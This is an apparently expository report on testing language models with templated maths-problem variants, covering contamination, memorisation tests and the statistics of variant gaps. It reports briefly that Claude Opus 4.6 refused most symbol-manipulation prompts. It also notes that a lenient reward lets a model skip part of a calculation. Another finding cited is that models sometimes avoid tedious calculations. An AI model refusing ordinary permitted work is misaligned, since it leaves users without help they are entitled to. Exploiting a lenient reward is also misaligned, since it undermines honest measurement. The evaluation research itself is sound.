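A generator that imitates real life can have a small *q* by accident. If 95 per cent of real discounts were 10 per cent, a score of 95 per cent would be a fair estimate of how often the model gives customers the right bill, but it would not show whether the model can calculate discounts. An evaluator who wants to measure both can keep the realistic frequencies, include enough instances with unusual discounts to estimate *b*, and report *a* and *b* separately. With only 288 possible instances, the evaluator could also run them all, 72 at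 each discount.

All 288 instances use the same formula, so their number is a poor measure of how varied they are. After allowing for question difficulty and model strength, Shalyt and colleagues estimated that their 35,368 problems carried about as much information as 1,440 independent ones.

### How deep the change goes

Changes also differ in how much of the original solution still works. The table gives four depths, with examples from the shop question.

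| What changes | Example | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Values within the familiar range | 7 boxes at £25, 20 per cent off | The method, with similar arithmetic |
| Values outside it | 4,318 boxes at £25,719, 10 per cent off | The method, with much harder arithmetic |
| Wording and meaning | Four months at a gym that costs £25 a month, 10 per cent off | The calculation, once the model has recognised it |
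| The solution method | 4 boxes at £25, 10 per cent off every box after the first | Only parts of the method |

A change that looks small can alter the method needed to solve a problem. ASyMOB does not allow replacing *x*² with *x*^(2*B*) in the integral above, because the solution would then need the gamma function, a more advanced tool. In MATH-Perturb, Huang and colleagues sometimes changed the method just by making a number larger, so that trying every case was no longer practical and the solver had to find a general formula.

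### New numbers

Recent models do well on problems with familiar numbers and new names. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. When the model reasoned in words, changing the names and numbers lowered its accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Letting it write and run code did not make it more robust.

In the version of MATH-Perturb where the old method still works, most of the 18 models also lost only a few points. GPT-4o went from 67 to 62 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from 92 to 91. Huang and colleagues had taken problems from both the training and test sets of MATH. Although they changed the numbers in similar ways in both, the losses came mainly from the training problems, which were more likely to be familiar to the models. The clearest case is MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, which fell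 from 32 to 7 per cent on the training problems but went from 5 to 8 on the test problems.

ASyMOB goes well outside the familiar range by replacing the inserted letters with random whole numbers of 1 to 10 digits, either all at once or one at a time. It also has a "0-digit" setting, which replaces every inserted letter with 1. This only adds redundant 1s and leaves the mathematics unchanged, but it still lowered some scores considerably. The table gives the percentage of problems solved without running code, with SymPy for comparison. The numeric column pools all the digit lengths.

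| Solver | Originals | New numbers | Letters | Disguised forms of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95 | 78.1 | 71.8 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 72.6 | 75.9 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 32.3 | 34.5 | 9.3 |
| SymPy | 100 | 65.2 | 56.7 | 21.9 |

Shalyt and colleagues take the falls in score as a sign that models rely on memorised patterns. But SymPy, which has memorised nothing, fell further than the best models in every column. Its perfect score on the originals is partly due to selection, because the developers used algebra software to validate the originals. Even so, its results suggest that many of the variants are simply harder, so the size of a model's fall is a poor measure of how much it had memorised.

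A better indication comes from an experiment that put the original problem and its answer in the prompt. With every letter set to 1, this raised the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and a Nemotron model by 2, 27 and 43.5 per cent. On variants with three-digit numbers or three letters, the average gains were only 2, 5.1 and 6.8 per cent. Evaluators can run the same experiment to find how much a problem must change before knowing the original is little help.

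### New wording and meaning

The last column of the table covers problems that look different from the originals but are equivalent to them. The generator inserts expressions that equal 1, such as sin²(−*Ax*) + cos²(*Ax*), so the answer does not change. The models could simplify each expression on its own, but the weaker models struggled when it was part of a larger problem, and GPT-4.1 scored less than half of what it had on the originals.

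Singh and colleagues changed the story of a word problem but kept the calculation, for example turning a problem about a spreading plague into one about a rumour. They told a language model either to rewrite the original question with the same numbers or to invent a new question from the answer. They applied this to GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, a set of variants with distractors and altered arithmetic. The table shows the drop in accuracy relative to GSM8K, in percentage points. The two GPT models used their medium reasoning setting.

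| Variants | Average of 14 models and settings | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| New names and numbers | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| New story | 4.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| New story, names and numbers | 8.3 | 7.6 | 11.8 |
| GSM-Plus | 5.4 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| GSM-Plus with a new story | 13.5 | 9.1 | 18.4 |

Combining new stories with other changes lowered scores more than either did alone, even for models that reason at length. However, Singh and colleagues first tried each variant on three other models and discarded many of those on which all three gave the same answer, since they were probably too easy. The figures therefore don't describe a typical rewritten problem. Choosing variants that some models get wrong will lower other models' scores too, whether or not they have memorised the original problems. With this filter at its strictest, scores on the combined variants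 fell by about 28 per cent.

If a variant keeps the original answer, a model can also get it right by recalling that answer. During quality checks, Singh and colleagues found faulty variants in which the numbers had changed by mistake, making the original answer wrong. Models sometimes gave it anyway. Changing the numbers as well as the story is therefore a better test of whether a model recognises the calculation.

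*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which tested the strongest models in these studies, rearranged the text of competition problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8 per cent, but some rearrangements caused large falls. Gemini's score dropped from 99 to 65 per cent when one layout ran vertically instead of horizontally. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent on average and refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem.

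### A new method

In the other version of MATH-Perturb, the method that solved the original problem fails, but the text stays so close to the original that a standard similarity search almost always paired the two problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote the changes, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or removing a symmetry that had made the problem easy. All 18 models scored lower than on the originals, with drops of 14 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and 28 for GPT-4o.

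These are large falls, but the new problems are harder by design. To find out how much was due to memorised methods, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two 2024 models. They attributed about 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. Most of the errors therefore had ordinary causes, such as algebra slips and missed cases. The percentages are rough because the samples are very small.

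The tools available to the model also matter. Huang and colleagues did not let models run code, because a short program that searches every possibility could solve many of the problems. An agent with a code interpreter might solve both the original and the modified problem with the same search, without having to change its method.

### Graded changes and searches for hard variants

A single set of variants gives one score, whereas a graded series can show where a model starts to fail. Golsefid used seven kinds of change, including paraphrase, typing errors, irrelevant context and conflicting instructions, each at five levels. For most of them, the level depends on how much the text has changed:

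severity = 1 − 2*M*/*T*

Here *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. Each variant goes into the level it reached, which may differ from the level the evaluator requested, so a light rewrite doesn't count as a severe one. The formula compares only characters, though, so changing "10 per cent off" to "10 pounds off" counts as a small edit even though it changes the calculation.

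A model's *collapse point* is the first level at which its accuracy falls below 80 per cent of its accuracy on the originals. Neither o4-mini nor Gemini 2.5 Flash reached it for paraphrase, typing errors, formatting or extra context. GPT-4o-mini reached it at the lowest level of irrelevant context, and the small open-weight model Phi-4-mini reached it at the second level of typing errors.

When Golsefid pooled all seven kinds of change, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98 per cent on the originals to 65 per cent at the top level. The drop came largely from questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to point out the problem, rather than from a general decline. Only the top level contained these questions, and o4-mini handled fewer than one in ten correctly. The other levels for that kind of change contained different sorts of unanswerable question, such as ones with missing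 information. Because these levels were categories rather than degrees of one thing, averaging them with the other kinds of change produced a misleading curve.

Mondorf and colleagues instead searched for the variants that are hardest for a particular model. They collected 200 of the model's correct responses to other variants of the same template and recorded its internal activity during each. They then measured the distance between its activity on a new variant and its activity during those correct responses. If the activity were a single number *h*, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* over the correct responses, the distance would be (*h* − *μ*)²/*σ*². The full version uses thousands of numbers and allows for correlations between them. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic, a wrong answer had a larger distance than a right one about 80 per cent of the time.

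The search starts from one variant and tries new values for one parameter at a time, along with a few new random variants. It keeps the 16 variants with the largest distances and repeats this for 15 rounds. After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's median accuracy on the kept variants was zero. Over all the variants explored, Qwen-2.5-72B fell 9.0 per cent below its score on the original problems, compared with 2.2 per cent for the same number of random variants. Some models' scores fell much less, such as Llama-3.1-70B's, which fell by 2.3 per cent.

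Mondorf and colleagues argue that random sampling overstates robustness. This is true if robustness means that a model never fails on a problem of this type. For typical performance, random variants give the right estimate and the search gives one that is too low. A large drop in score also doesn't show that the model had memorised the originals, since a search for difficult variants may find ones with harder arithmetic. The evaluator doesn't need the search for a template as small as the shop question, because they can run every instance. For larger templates, the distance measure requires access to the model's internals, although a simpler version that compares only the text of the responses predicted errors nearly as well. The experiments covered Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 models, so they don't show how many failures the same search would find in a model such as GPT-5.4.

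## How many variants are needed and whether a gap is real

Variants of the same template resemble one another, so an evaluator learns much less from a fiftieth variant than from a new question. Templates make it easy to generate thousands of variants, which can make a test look more precise than it is. An evaluator who counts each variant as a separate question can easily mistake a chance difference for a real variant gap. GSM-Symbolic, the best-known study of this kind, has drawn this criticism.

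### The GSM-Symbolic result

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic in October 2024, when the best models already solved about 95 per cent of GSM8K. They tested 25 models on 5,000 variants, 50 from each of 100 templates. The models ranged from open-weight models with 2 billion weights to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

| Model | 100 originals | 5,000 variants | Change |
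|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | −11.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | −11.5 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | −7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | −5.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | −0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | +1.5 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that every model's performance dropped, but their full table shows 22 falls and three rises. The two most extreme changes, a 24.4-point fall for Gemma-7B and a 13.6-point rise for Llama3-8B, are doubtful because each model has exactly the same variant score as its instruction-tuned version. This looks like a copying error. When Długosz and colleagues re-ran these models, Gemma-7B's score fell by 0.3 points and Llama3-8B's fell by 7.6.

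Changing only the names in a question affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the lower scores. They also hypothesised that language models of the time could not reason logically.

They used a one-sample t-test to check that the falls were not due to chance. The test compares the average of the 50 set scores with the score on the originals. The set scores typically had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so their average is accurate to about 0.4 points (3/√50), and a gap of one point would count as significant. But the test treats the score on the originals as exact, when it comes from only 100 questions. It also treats the 50 sets as independent, although they all use the same templates.

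### Templates count for more than variants

Suppose a model always solves two-thirds of the templates in a test and gets variants of the other third right 40 per cent of the time. Its average score is 80 per cent. A second evaluator who built the same kind of test could get a different score because their templates were easier or harder for the model, or because they used the same templates but happened to draw easier or harder values.

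The *between-template variance* measures how much the model's success rate differs across templates. It is the average squared distance of those rates from 0.8, here ⅔ × 0.2² + ⅓ × 0.4² = 0.08. The *within-template variance* measures how unpredictable the result is once the template is known. A template that the model solves with probability *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*), so the average is ⅓ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.08. The two add up to 0.16, the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer at 80 per cent accuracy.

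With *T* templates and *K* variants of each, the standard error of the average score (its typical distance from the score on an unlimited supply of such templates) is

standard error = √(between-template variance / *T* + within-template variance / *TK*)

Extra variants reduce only the second term. The table applies the formula to this model.

| Templates | Variants of each | Total questions | Standard error, points |
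|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.3 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.6 |

GSM-Symbolic has 100 templates with 50 variants each, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points. A score of 80 per cent would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 74 to 86. An evaluator who treated the 5,000 variants as independent questions would calculate a standard error of 0.6 points and an interval of 79 to 81. The 5,000 variants measure average accuracy only about as precisely as 196 unrelated questions would.

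Published results suggest that the assumed equal split between the two variances is reasonable. The 50 sets in GSM-Symbolic share their templates, so their scores differ only because of the values drawn. Multiplying the variance of those scores by 100 therefore estimates the within-template variance. For the 20 models that Długosz and colleagues re-ran, this estimate is between about a third and three-quarters of the total variance, and close to half for many. At 80 per cent accuracy, shares in that range would give GSM-Symbolic's design a standard error of 2.1 to 3.3 points.

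Whether the between-template variance matters depends on the claim. If an evaluator wants to know only how a model does on these 100 templates, the variance doesn't count towards the standard error, which is 0.4 points. A claim about grade-school mathematics, or about reasoning, also covers templates that nobody has written, so its standard error has to include the variance. Psychologists call leaving it out the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, after experiments that tested people on a few words and drew conclusions about words in general.

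Evaluations of language models often seem to report standard errors that are too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates them by 40 to 60 per cent. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out better methods. The free software library *evalci* (2026) has a function for *clustered* standard errors, which account for groups of related questions.

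### Choosing the number of variants

For a fixed number of questions, the average score is most precise with one variant per template and as many templates as possible. But writing and checking a template takes work, while another variant costs only one more run of the model. If a template costs *c* times as much as a run, the most precise design for a given budget has

*K* = √(*c* × within-template variance / between-template variance)

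When the variances are equal and a template costs as much as 100 runs, the formula gives 10 variants per template; at *c* = 2,500 it gives 50. The calculation is rough because nobody knows the variances beforehand, but a pilot with a few dozen templates and five variants of each would give a usable estimate of them. An evaluator who also wants to measure the model's consistency within a template will need more variants than this.

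### Comparing the originals with their variants

To measure the variant gap, an evaluator should compare each original with its own variants. A hard template lowers the scores on both, so its difficulty mostly cancels out.

1. For each template, score the original as 1 or 0 and subtract the share of its variants that the model solved.
2. Average these differences. The result is the variant gap.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the differences by √*T* to get the standard error.

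If the model solves each original with the same probability as its variants, only the within-template variance affects the error in the gap. The original contributes all of that variance, and the average of 50 variants contributes a fiftieth of it. For the model with 80 per cent accuracy, the standard error of the gap is √(0.08 × (1 + 1/50)/100), or 2.9 points. This matches the earlier figure because the within-template and between-template variances are equal. Without the pairing, the standard error would be 4.9 points.

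A gap usually counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time, which requires a gap of about 1.96 standard errors. So with 100 templates, an evaluator cannot tell a gap of less than about 5.6 points from chance. For a model with 95 per cent accuracy, the threshold is about 3.1 points, because its answers vary less. The fall of 3.3 points for o1-preview is close to that threshold.

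To reduce the standard error, the evaluator needs more templates. Drawing more variants hardly helps, because each template still has only one original. Even with unlimited variants, the standard error would be 2.8 points. Running the original repeatedly only averages out randomness in the model's answers to the original's particular values.

Detecting a gap reliably also takes more templates than the significance threshold suggests. With 100 templates, a true gap of 5.6 points would reach significance only about half the time, since the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To be detected four times in five, the usual standard, a true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 8 points. Detecting a 2-point gap this reliably would take about 1,600 templates, more than the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set.

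A simple way to check for chance without these formulas is to pick one variant from each template, treat these as the originals, and measure the gap between them and the rest. Repeating this many times shows how large a gap chance produces when no variant is special. The spread of GSM-Symbolic's 50 set scores provides nearly the same information. Mirzadeh and colleagues noted that a model's score on the originals was often more than one standard deviation from the centre of that spread, but chance alone would put a score that far out about a third of the time. The distance was 1.7 standard deviations for Phi-3.5-mini, which is weak evidence of a real gap, and 3.3 for Phi-2, which is hard to explain by chance.

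The same pairing helps when comparing two models. If both answer the same variants, the evaluator can compare them template by template, so neither benefits from easier values. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Wang showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

### Two re-examinations of GSM-Symbolic

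*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) was the first detailed re-analysis of the GSM-Symbolic results. It used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model were equally good at the original questions and the variants. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. The published scores of two of these four models, Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, are doubtful. Ivanova and colleagues did not have results for individual questions, so they could not pair originals with variants, and their test would have missed some gaps that a paired test could detect.

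They also tested for a general decline across models. Some of the 25 models are versions of the same model, so they chose one from each of seven families, first the largest and then the smallest. The probability of a difference this consistent arising by chance was 4.7 per cent for the largest models and 7.8 per cent for the smallest. This is weak evidence of a general decline.

Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that any model that makes occasional arithmetic slips will show a spread of scores across the 50 sets. The spread also grows as accuracy approaches 50 per cent. On 100 independent questions, the standard deviation is 2.2 points at 95 per cent accuracy and 5 points at 50 per cent. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it striking that a model's score varied when only names and numbers changed, and that it varied more on harder questions, but neither result needs a special explanation.

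In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. They argued that a model that truly understands a question should solve every version in which only the names differ, and one that doesn't should fail them all, so chance should play almost no part. Gemma2-9B did not behave like this. Their standard for understanding is reasonable, and it is a good argument for measuring consistency directly. But a model can be inconsistent without having seen the original questions, so inconsistency alone is not evidence of a gap between originals and variants.

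Długosz and colleagues had results for individual questions because they ran 20 of the open-weight models themselves, using the original prompt. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models. To test each change in score, they fitted a *mixed-effects model*, a type of regression. Here it predicts whether an answer is right from whether the question is an original or a variant and from a baseline for the question's template, which allows some templates to be harder than others. The baseline is a *random effect*, meaning that the regression treats the 100 templates as a sample from a wider population.

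The researchers used the *bootstrap* to find out how much the estimates depended on the choice of templates. They drew 100 templates at random, keeping all the results for each template together and returning it to the pool before drawing the next. Some templates therefore appeared twice or more in a sample and others not at all. They refitted the regression on 2,000 such samples for each model, and the spread of the estimates shows their uncertainty. Drawing individual variants instead of whole templates would have treated the 5,000 questions as independent again.

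Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, and all 8 scored lower. The smallest significant drop was 6.9 points and the largest non-significant drop was 7.1, roughly what the simple formula predicts for 100 templates.

Testing 20 models at the 5 per cent level would produce one false alarm on average even if no model had a gap. The *Holm–Bonferroni correction* reduces this risk by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. For Phi-3.5-mini, whose score fell by 7.6 points, the p-value rises from 1.3 to 25 per cent. Only Phi-2's fall, from 60.0 to 39.7 per cent, remains significant after the correction.

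The other 19 models may still have had a gap, because a test with 100 templates would usually miss a true gap of 3 or 4 points. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, which would be very unlikely if each score were independently as likely to rise as to fall. But the models are related to one another and answered the same 100 originals. If those originals happened to have slightly easier values than usual, most of the scores would fall together.

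The original problems do seem to have had smaller numbers. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that one template, about a child's toys, drew the total from between 100 and 500, although the original total was 62. Using a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the template's sums right 82.1 per cent of the time, compared with 86.6 per cent for ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's fall on the whole benchmark, but it comes from a single template.

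Długosz and colleagues found the same shift across the whole test. They measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their base-10 logarithms. For 4 boxes at £25 with 10 per cent off, the sum is 0.6 + 1.4 + 1 = 3. For 400 boxes at £2,500 with the same discount, it is 7. Including this measure in the regression separates the effect of larger numbers from any other effect of changing the question.

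With that adjustment, four of the eight falls were no longer significant, but the size of the remaining gap varied. The regression gives each gap as an *odds ratio*, where 1 means no difference and lower values mean worse performance on the variants. For Phi-3.5-mini the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so the larger numbers in the variants may explain much of the fall. For Gemma-2B it rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, which made the fall non-significant but left most of the estimated gap.

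The falls stayed significant only for Phi-2, Gemma2-9B, Mathstral-7B and Llama3-8B. Most of these falls also depended on the prompt. Five of the eight models, including Gemma2-9B, Mathstral-7B and Llama3-8B, had no significant fall under any of four new formats for the worked examples that came before each question. When Phi-2 wrote short programs for a computer to run, its 20-point fall became a non-significant rise of 3.6 points. It could apparently set up the calculations in the variants but often got the arithmetic wrong.

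All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 27 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about current models. Even for these models, the scores depend on details of the setup. Gemma2-2B solved 46 of the 100 originals in the first study but only 24 in the second, perhaps because the published model had changed in the meantime. A standard error calculated from a single run would not have included that difference.

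### A significant gap from ambiguous questions

Some gaps are far too large to be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues also made a version of their test called GSM-NoOp, in which each question contains an extra remark that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis over three days and five of them are "a bit smaller than average", and some models subtracted those five. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 per cent on the ordinary variants to 63.1 per cent on GSM-NoOp. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every model's fall relative to the original questions was significant.

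*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 variants. Scores fell by close to the original amounts. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the remarks and judged that only 117 were irrelevant. Many of the others could reasonably change the answer, such as a remark that bags of the same product used to hold a different weight. On the 117 variants that passed, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is within chance.

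With so few questions, the test could have missed a fall of a few points, but not a fall of 30. The filter is a more serious concern, because a language model may approve the remarks that other language models also find easy to ignore. Still, the result makes ambiguity a plausible explanation for much of the original fall. Significance tests can't detect this kind of problem, and adding more ambiguous variants would only make the gap more statistically significant.

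### Average, worst-case and all-variant scores

The average score estimates how often a model will solve the next question drawn from the generator. It does not show whether the model always fails on a few templates or makes occasional errors on all of them. The *all-variant score*, the share of templates solved in every variant, helps to separate these cases. Srivastava and colleagues used a score of this kind for their rewritten MATH problems, and two other benchmarks with randomised questions, DynaMath and UGMathBench, also use one.

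Model A solves every variant of two-thirds of the templates and gets variants of the rest right 40 per cent of the time. Model B gets any variant of any template right 80 per cent of the time. The table gives each model's expected scores, in per cent.

| Variants per template | Average, A and B | All-variant, A | All-variant, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 80 | 69 | 51 |
| 10 | 80 | 67 | 11 |
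| 50 | 80 | 67 | 0 |

The two models have the same average, but testing with 10 variants shows that A is reliable on most templates and B on none. Someone choosing a model to calculate customers' bills might prefer A, since they could find out which kinds of bill it gets wrong and handle those separately.

Real models fall somewhere between these two. In the runs by Długosz and colleagues, Gemma2-27B-it averaged 87.6 per cent on the variants. On 56 of the 100 templates, it got the original and every variant right, or got them all wrong. It failed only 10 originals, so at most 10 of the 56 were all wrong, and its all-variant score was between 46 and 56 per cent. A model with the same average whose errors were spread evenly over the templates would have scored close to zero.

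The all-variant score falls as the number of variants grows, so scores based on 3 and 50 variants are not comparable, and a score means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of variants. The score is also sensitive to faulty questions. If 1 per cent of variants have a wrong answer key, independently of one another, about 40 per cent of templates with 50 variants will contain at least one, and a perfect model would fail all of those templates. With 3 variants per template, only 3 per cent would be affected. Variants that nearly every model fails are worth checking before an evaluator reports a low all-variant score.

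"Worst-case" can mean the worst result on each template, averaged over the templates, which is the same as the all-variant score. It can also mean the lowest score among several parallel sets, such as the 50 in GSM-Symbolic. This second score is much less useful because variants of different templates are grouped into sets arbitrarily, and the lowest score drops as the evaluator draws more sets. Among 50 sets, chance alone typically puts the lowest score about 2.2 standard deviations below the average and the highest as far above it. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the two would be about 13 points apart, close to the gap of more than 12 points that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported for Gemma2-9B.

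## What a drop in score, or its absence, says about the model

A variant gap too large to be chance can have several causes, not all of which involve contamination. The model may have recalled the original answers or used a rule that works only for the original values. It may have chosen the right method but made an arithmetic error. The variants may also be harder, or the model may have had trouble with the format of the questions or answers.

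### Finding the cause of a gap

The model's wrong answers are the easiest evidence to get about why its score dropped. For each cause, the table gives a typical response to the variant with 7 boxes at £25 each and 20 per cent off, for which the right answer is £140. It also gives a follow-up run that helps to separate that cause from the others.

| Cause | Typical response | Follow-up run | Result that points to this cause |
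|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled answer | £90 | Show only the first part of the original question | The model still completes it or answers £90 |
| Rule tied to an old value | £157.50 | Put the discount back to 10 per cent and keep the other new values | Accuracy recovers |
| Weak arithmetic | £145, after writing 7 × 25 × 0.8 | Provide a calculator | The gap closes |
| Harder variants | No fixed pattern | Match the number sizes, or test a competent solver | The gap closes, or the solver has one too |
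| Format trouble | A correct answer that the grader rejects, or no final answer | Change the prompt format and check the grader | The gap closes |

Each follow-up should include the original tasks as well as the variants. If giving the model a calculator raises both scores by 10 points, the gap is unchanged, so arithmetic did not cause it. A gap can have several causes, so one follow-up may close only part of it.

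A model that has memorised a question can often complete its text when given only the beginning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems and reached the right answer for 53.6 per cent. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's figures dropped to 0 and 2 per cent.

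The result depends on where the evaluator cuts the question. Given 80 per cent of the text, both models completed 5 per cent of the LiveMathBench problems exactly, presumably because some endings are easy to guess. The safest place to cut is before the numbers that determine the answer, so that the model cannot calculate it. Even then, the test can miss a model that remembers the answer but not the wording.

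An evaluator can restore one parameter at a time to its original value to tell whether the model is recalling an answer or using a rule that only works with one of the original values. The rule will work again once that value is restored, but a recalled answer will stay wrong as long as the other changes still alter the right answer.

An evaluator can give the model a calculator to tell whether its score fell because of weak arithmetic or a wrong method, provided that the model can't also use the tool to search for the answer, as it could with a code interpreter. Results with code can still be informative. For example, Phi-2's score fell by 20 points on GSM-Symbolic, but the drop disappeared when the model wrote programs. Without tools, the evaluator can test the arithmetic separately by removing the story and asking only for 7 × 25 × 0.8.

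A calculator may also close a gap in scores that has little to do with calculation mistakes. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on generated mathematics problems of increasing complexity and found that low accuracy on the hardest ones could come from models avoiding tedious calculations rather than making errors in them. Models also often found a correct solution early, then kept checking it and sometimes abandoned it. The evaluator has to read the model's working to tell these causes apart.

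The evaluator can test whether the variants are harder by keeping only those with numbers about as large as the originals', such as 6 boxes at £35 but not 37 boxes at £48.60. This test overlaps with giving the model a calculator, since large numbers are mainly a problem for a model with weak arithmetic. Variants can also be harder for other reasons, such as ambiguous wording. A model that predates the original questions can't have memorised them, so if its scores on the originals and the variants differ by a similar amount, the variants are probably harder.

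Format problems produce a gap between the original and variant scores when the variants need a different kind of answer, such as pounds and pence instead of whole pounds. They can also distort both scores. Chat models receive their prompts in a template, a fixed set of markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. Wu and colleagues found that the official template substantially lowered the MATH-500 scores of two Qwen2.5 base models, which had not been trained on dialogue. Without the template, Qwen2.5 models did better on three-step sums than on shorter ones. This has no obvious arithmetical explanation, so format may be the cause there too.

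### Fresh arithmetic and the Qwen2.5 results

The partial-question test was part of an attempt to explain why Qwen2.5 models had improved on MATH-500 in other researchers' experiments with random rewards, while Llama models gained little or nothing. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics, but they normally reward correct answers. Wu and colleagues considered that either the problems and answers were in Qwen2.5's earlier training data and reinforcement learning helped it retrieve the answers, or the model was good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training.

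If mathematical strength were the explanation, random rewards should also help on new problems. The researchers therefore wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, that builds sums from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The sums have between 1 and 20 steps, with 1,000 problems of each length. Many answers run to several decimal places, so an exact match is very unlikely. For a submitted answer *a* and a right answer *b*, the reward was

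reward = 1 − ½ min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − ½ min(|*a* − *b*|/|*b*|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |*b*| to avoid dividing by zero. For one sum, whose answer is 8586.00036544592, a model earns 0.9998 for answering 8586 and about 0.5 for 8587. This leniency creates a shortcut. The sum is 45² + 81² plus a complicated fraction worth less than 0.0004, so a model that ignores the fraction loses almost nothing.

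With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on 5-step and 10-step calculations. Random rewards made its training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and its performance collapsed when the researchers rewarded wrong answers. They concluded that its gains on MATH-500 under random rewards came from contamination.

The partial-question test is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500. The fresh sums are weaker evidence about why random rewards helped, because they differ from competition problems in many ways besides being new. Part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the chat template. According to Wu and colleagues, the training method also tends to reinforce outputs to which the model already gives high probability. A model could give an answer high probability because it has memorised the problem or because the problem is easy for it. Repeating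 the experiment on new competition problems of similar difficulty would separate these explanations better.

The Qwen model also seems to have been better at arithmetic than the Llama model. After training with correct rewards, it did better on the fresh sums than the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not. A model with a contaminated score can therefore still have much of the skill.

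### Memorisation and skill can grow together

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies this combination with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Anna says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knaves". Ben can't be telling the truth, so he is a knave and Anna is a knight. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knight", the answer reverses, and Anna is the knave. The paper's puzzle generator makes such changes automatically, replacing a statement or part of one and checking that the solution is different. It can also change only the presentation, for example by using unusual names or reordering the statements.

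Their memorisation score combines a model's accuracy with its *consistency*, the share of the puzzles it solves that it still solves after a small change:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.3. The variant gap is smaller if the model also solves the changed versions of puzzles it originally failed. If it solves 5 of these, it gets 65 variants right and the gap is 25 points.

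An unreliable model can get a high memorisation score without having memorised anything. If it has an independent 80 per cent chance of solving any puzzle, it does equally well on originals and variants on average, but its memorisation score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Comparing scores on training puzzles with scores on unseen ones is therefore important. Xie and colleagues did this after fine-tuning (further training) Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, mostly on 1,000 puzzles at a time. Memorisation scores were generally higher on the training puzzles, reaching about 0.5 on those with eight people. Changing the logic lowered consistency more than most changes of wording did.

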